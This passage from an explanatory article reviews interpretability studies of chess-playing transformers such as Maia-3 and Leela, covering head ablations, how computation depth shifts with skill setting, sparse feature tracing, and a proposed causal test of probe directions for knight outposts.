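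In about 92% of positions, the fork's logit first crossed a set threshold after the attention step of layer 5, the sixth of eight layers because the numbering starts at 0. For the second-best move, the figure was only 18%, so layer 5 is not simply where good moves get their scores. Litman also changed the boards so that the same knight move attacked less:

| What the knight move attacks | Positions in which its logit first crosses the threshold at layer 5 |
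|---|---|
| king and queen | about 92% |
| king only | about 70% |
| queen only | 32% |
| neither | 6% |

Most of the pattern remains when the knight move gives check without forking. This suggests that the layer handles forcing knight moves, with forks as the clearest case.

Ablating head 5 of layer 5 lowered the fork's logit by an average of 2.94, compared with at most 0.14 for any other head in the layer. After this ablation, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head.

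But this head may have little to do with forks as such. Its attention pattern closely follows knight moves, and the answer to every position in the main experiment was a knight move. In further checks, the network also used the head for strong knight moves that were not forks, but not for pawn forks of the king and queen. Litman concludes that the head may be better described as routing knight moves. An ablation can thus prove that a component matters without showing which concept it serves. A probe for knight outposts that really detects knight moves has the same problem.

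### How skill changes the depth of a computation

The preprint uses a Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500 Elo, and recorded how much each removal changed the fork's logit. The average depth of these effects, which Litman calls the causal centre of mass, is

Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all heads and an effect counts as positive whether the logit rises or falls. If removing one head in layer 2 changes the logit by 2, heads in layers 5 and 7 change it by 1 each, and no other head matters, the average depth is (4 + 5 + 7)/4 = 4.

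Raising the skill setting from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper for all four kinds of fork:

| Forking piece | Shift in average depth, in layers |
|---|---|
| knight | 0.88 |
| bishop | 0.55 |
| rook | 0.52 |
| pawn | 0.52 |

The average rose at each of the 18 steps. Over half of the shift for knight forks happened between 700 and 1100, so the average changes much faster at weak players' settings than at strong players' settings. These figures include only positions where the fork was the network's top move at every setting.

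To test whether greater confidence in the fork explained the shift, Litman measured blunders, which become less likely as skill rises. Their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, and quiet moves that attack nothing also shifted. Skill therefore changes the depth of computation for moves in general, and more strongly for knight forks. The point at which the fork's logit reaches 75% of its final value, which can be measured without ablation, also moved later.

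An average can shift without any computation moving from one layer to another. In the example with three heads, suppose the effect of the head in layer 7 grows from 1 to 4. The average depth rises from 4 to about 5.3, although the head in layer 2 has the same effect as before. Litman found something similar in the real network. One head in layer 2 contributed roughly the same amount at every setting, while the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four- to eightfold for knight forks and made up 30% of the total effect at 2500.

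Litman lists several limits. The main results come from one size of Maia-3, although early results for two other sizes look similar. The rules for finding forks could be better. The logit lens can miss features, as it can in Leela. Litman measures only attention heads, so the work doesn't locate whatever the feed-forward steps contribute.

### Tracing sparse features through Leela

A whole attention head may have several functions, so the effect of removing it is hard to interpret. In the preprint *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of BT4, a version of Leela, into smaller parts. They trained sparse substitutes for its feed-forward and attention steps. Each substitute approximates the original step with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one square.

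The researchers tested what some of these features mean by comparing them with rules. One attention feature in layer 7 and another in layer 8 seem to mark squares that the player's bishop can reach. In a sample of positions, the bishop could reach 86.3% of the squares where the layer 7 feature was active and 98.7% of those where the layer 8 feature was active.

To trace how the network arrives at a move, they follow these steps:

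1. Record which features are active in the position.
2. Subtract one feature's contribution and measure the change in the move's probability.
3. Keep the features with the largest effects.
4. Subtract each of these in turn and measure how the later features change.
5. Draw the strongest connections as a graph from the input to the move.

The main example is a position in which White can give checkmate with the queen on h7, where a white bishop on d3 protects it. Leela gives the mate a probability of only 28.75%, slightly less than it gives a pawn capture on g7.

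Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, bring information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues zeroed the attention from h7 to d3 in all three, the probability of the mate fell from 28.75% to 23.35%, a relative drop of about a fifth. Removing any one feature had only a weak effect.

They also tried a stronger intervention that subtracts twice each feature's contribution, and the probability fell to 0.7%. Subtracting the contribution once would remove it, but subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so the network receives evidence against the bishop's control of h7 instead of no evidence. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the three features normally provide almost all of the support for the mate.

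Two more interventions test what other features represent. One feature marks squares defended along a rank by an opposing rook. Copying its activation from g7 to h7, as though Black's rook defended h7, lowered the probability of the mate to 9.32%. Removing another feature, which detects White's pawn on g2, raised the probability to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that the network gives when the pawn is actually missing from the board. This agreement is good evidence that the pawn feature works as labeled.

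The detailed evidence on the bishop comes from a single position, and the sparse substitutes only approximate the network's own steps. This evidence is still a reason for caution about layer profiles, because similar information enters the residual stream at three different depths.

### Why a concept may have no single layer

Suppose three layers each add a signal of 1 when a bishop guards a square, and a later step counts the square as guarded if the total is at least 1. Any one signal is enough, so the output changes only if all three are removed. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the bishop's control of the square.

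A probe, however, could read the bishop's control after the first of the three layers, and its accuracy might then stay level while later layers repeat the signal. "The concept is at layer 1" would correctly describe the earliest point where a probe can read the concept, but not where the network computes it. Claims about a concept's layer should therefore specify the measurement, because the earliest readable layer, the layer with the highest probe accuracy, and the layer where an intervention changes the output most can all be different.

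In later layers, a probe might also read a concept from a square where the information no longer influences the move. Lin and colleagues examined 1,000 random positions and found that the features with large effects on a move become concentrated on its starting and destination squares as depth increases. By the last layer, nearly all of their effect comes from those two squares, which Leela's output step uses to calculate the move's score. In the 270-million-parameter network, the output comes from the move token alone, so after the last layer nothing on the 64 board squares can affect the estimate.

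### A causal test for outposts and centre control

It is unclear whether anyone has run a causal test for knight outposts or centre control, but two studies ran similar tests on other human concepts.

Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela with evaluation terms from Stockfish 8. For each term, they calculated which change in the activations would make the final output favour moves that raise it. Their main results concern four terms about threats and king safety. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 gave the largest improvement, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions helped much less. However, this method selects directions that change the output, so it can't show that the network uses a direction found by a probe. Stockfish's knight score is also too broad to isolate outposts.

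Jiao and colleagues instead picked sparse features by how well they distinguish positions with a concept from those without it. Amplifying these features in Maia-2 raised best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Here, the features that distinguished a concept well also affected the model's move. The 172 concepts include forks and control of open files but not outposts or centre control.

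A direct test of whether the 270-million-parameter network uses the concept of an outpost would start with a probe fitted to the pairs of boards proposed earlier. In each pair, the same knight move reaches an outpost on only one board.

The researcher would then edit the activation r so that the probe's score changes from s to a chosen value t:

r′ = r + ((t − s) / ‖v‖²) v

Here ‖v‖² is the sum of the probe's squared weights. In the logistic-regression example, with activation (2, −1), weights (1.5, 0.5) and bias −2, the score was 0.5. To lower it to −1, the edit subtracts 0.6 times the weights from the activation, which gives (1.1, −1.3). The new score is 1.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × (−1.3) − 2 = −1.

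The experiment would measure the change in the network's win percentage for the move. If an outpost is worth half a pawn, as in the hand-built network, removing it from an otherwise equal position should lower the win percentage by about 4.6 percentage points. That effect is small, but if its standard deviation across independent positions were 5 percentage points, averaging over 1,000 of them would give a standard error of only 0.16 points.

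Several comparisons are necessary:

- A random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance changes the estimate.
- The same edit on knight moves that don't reach an outpost shows whether the direction merely lowers the value of knight moves.
- Real boards on which a black pawn can chase the knight away show how large the change ought to be.
- Edits at several layers and tokens together test whether later layers restore the information from another copy.

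Repeating the edit at every layer would produce a causal profile to set beside the probe's layer profile. If outposts were hard to read at layer 15, the two together would narrow down the reason:

| Effect of editing early layers | Effect of editing layer 15 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| win percentage changes as expected | little or none | the network has already used the outpost in its estimate |
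| win percentage changes as expected | changes as expected | the outpost still matters, and the original probe had too few examples to find it |
| little or none, even with all copies edited | little or none | the network doesn't rely on the direction that the probe reads |

An inaccurate probe gives a poor direction for an edit, so for layer 15 the researcher would need to get the direction from a much larger set of examples or use the difference between average activations.

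Centre control needs more strictly chosen examples, because a probe for the STS theme could succeed by reading the move's destination square. An edit might then change only the network's information about where the piece lands. A fair pair of examples would use the same bishop move to d5 on two boards, with the bishop putting pressure on Black's position in one and attacking nothing important in the other. The researcher would need a rule that defines this pressure before fitting the probe.
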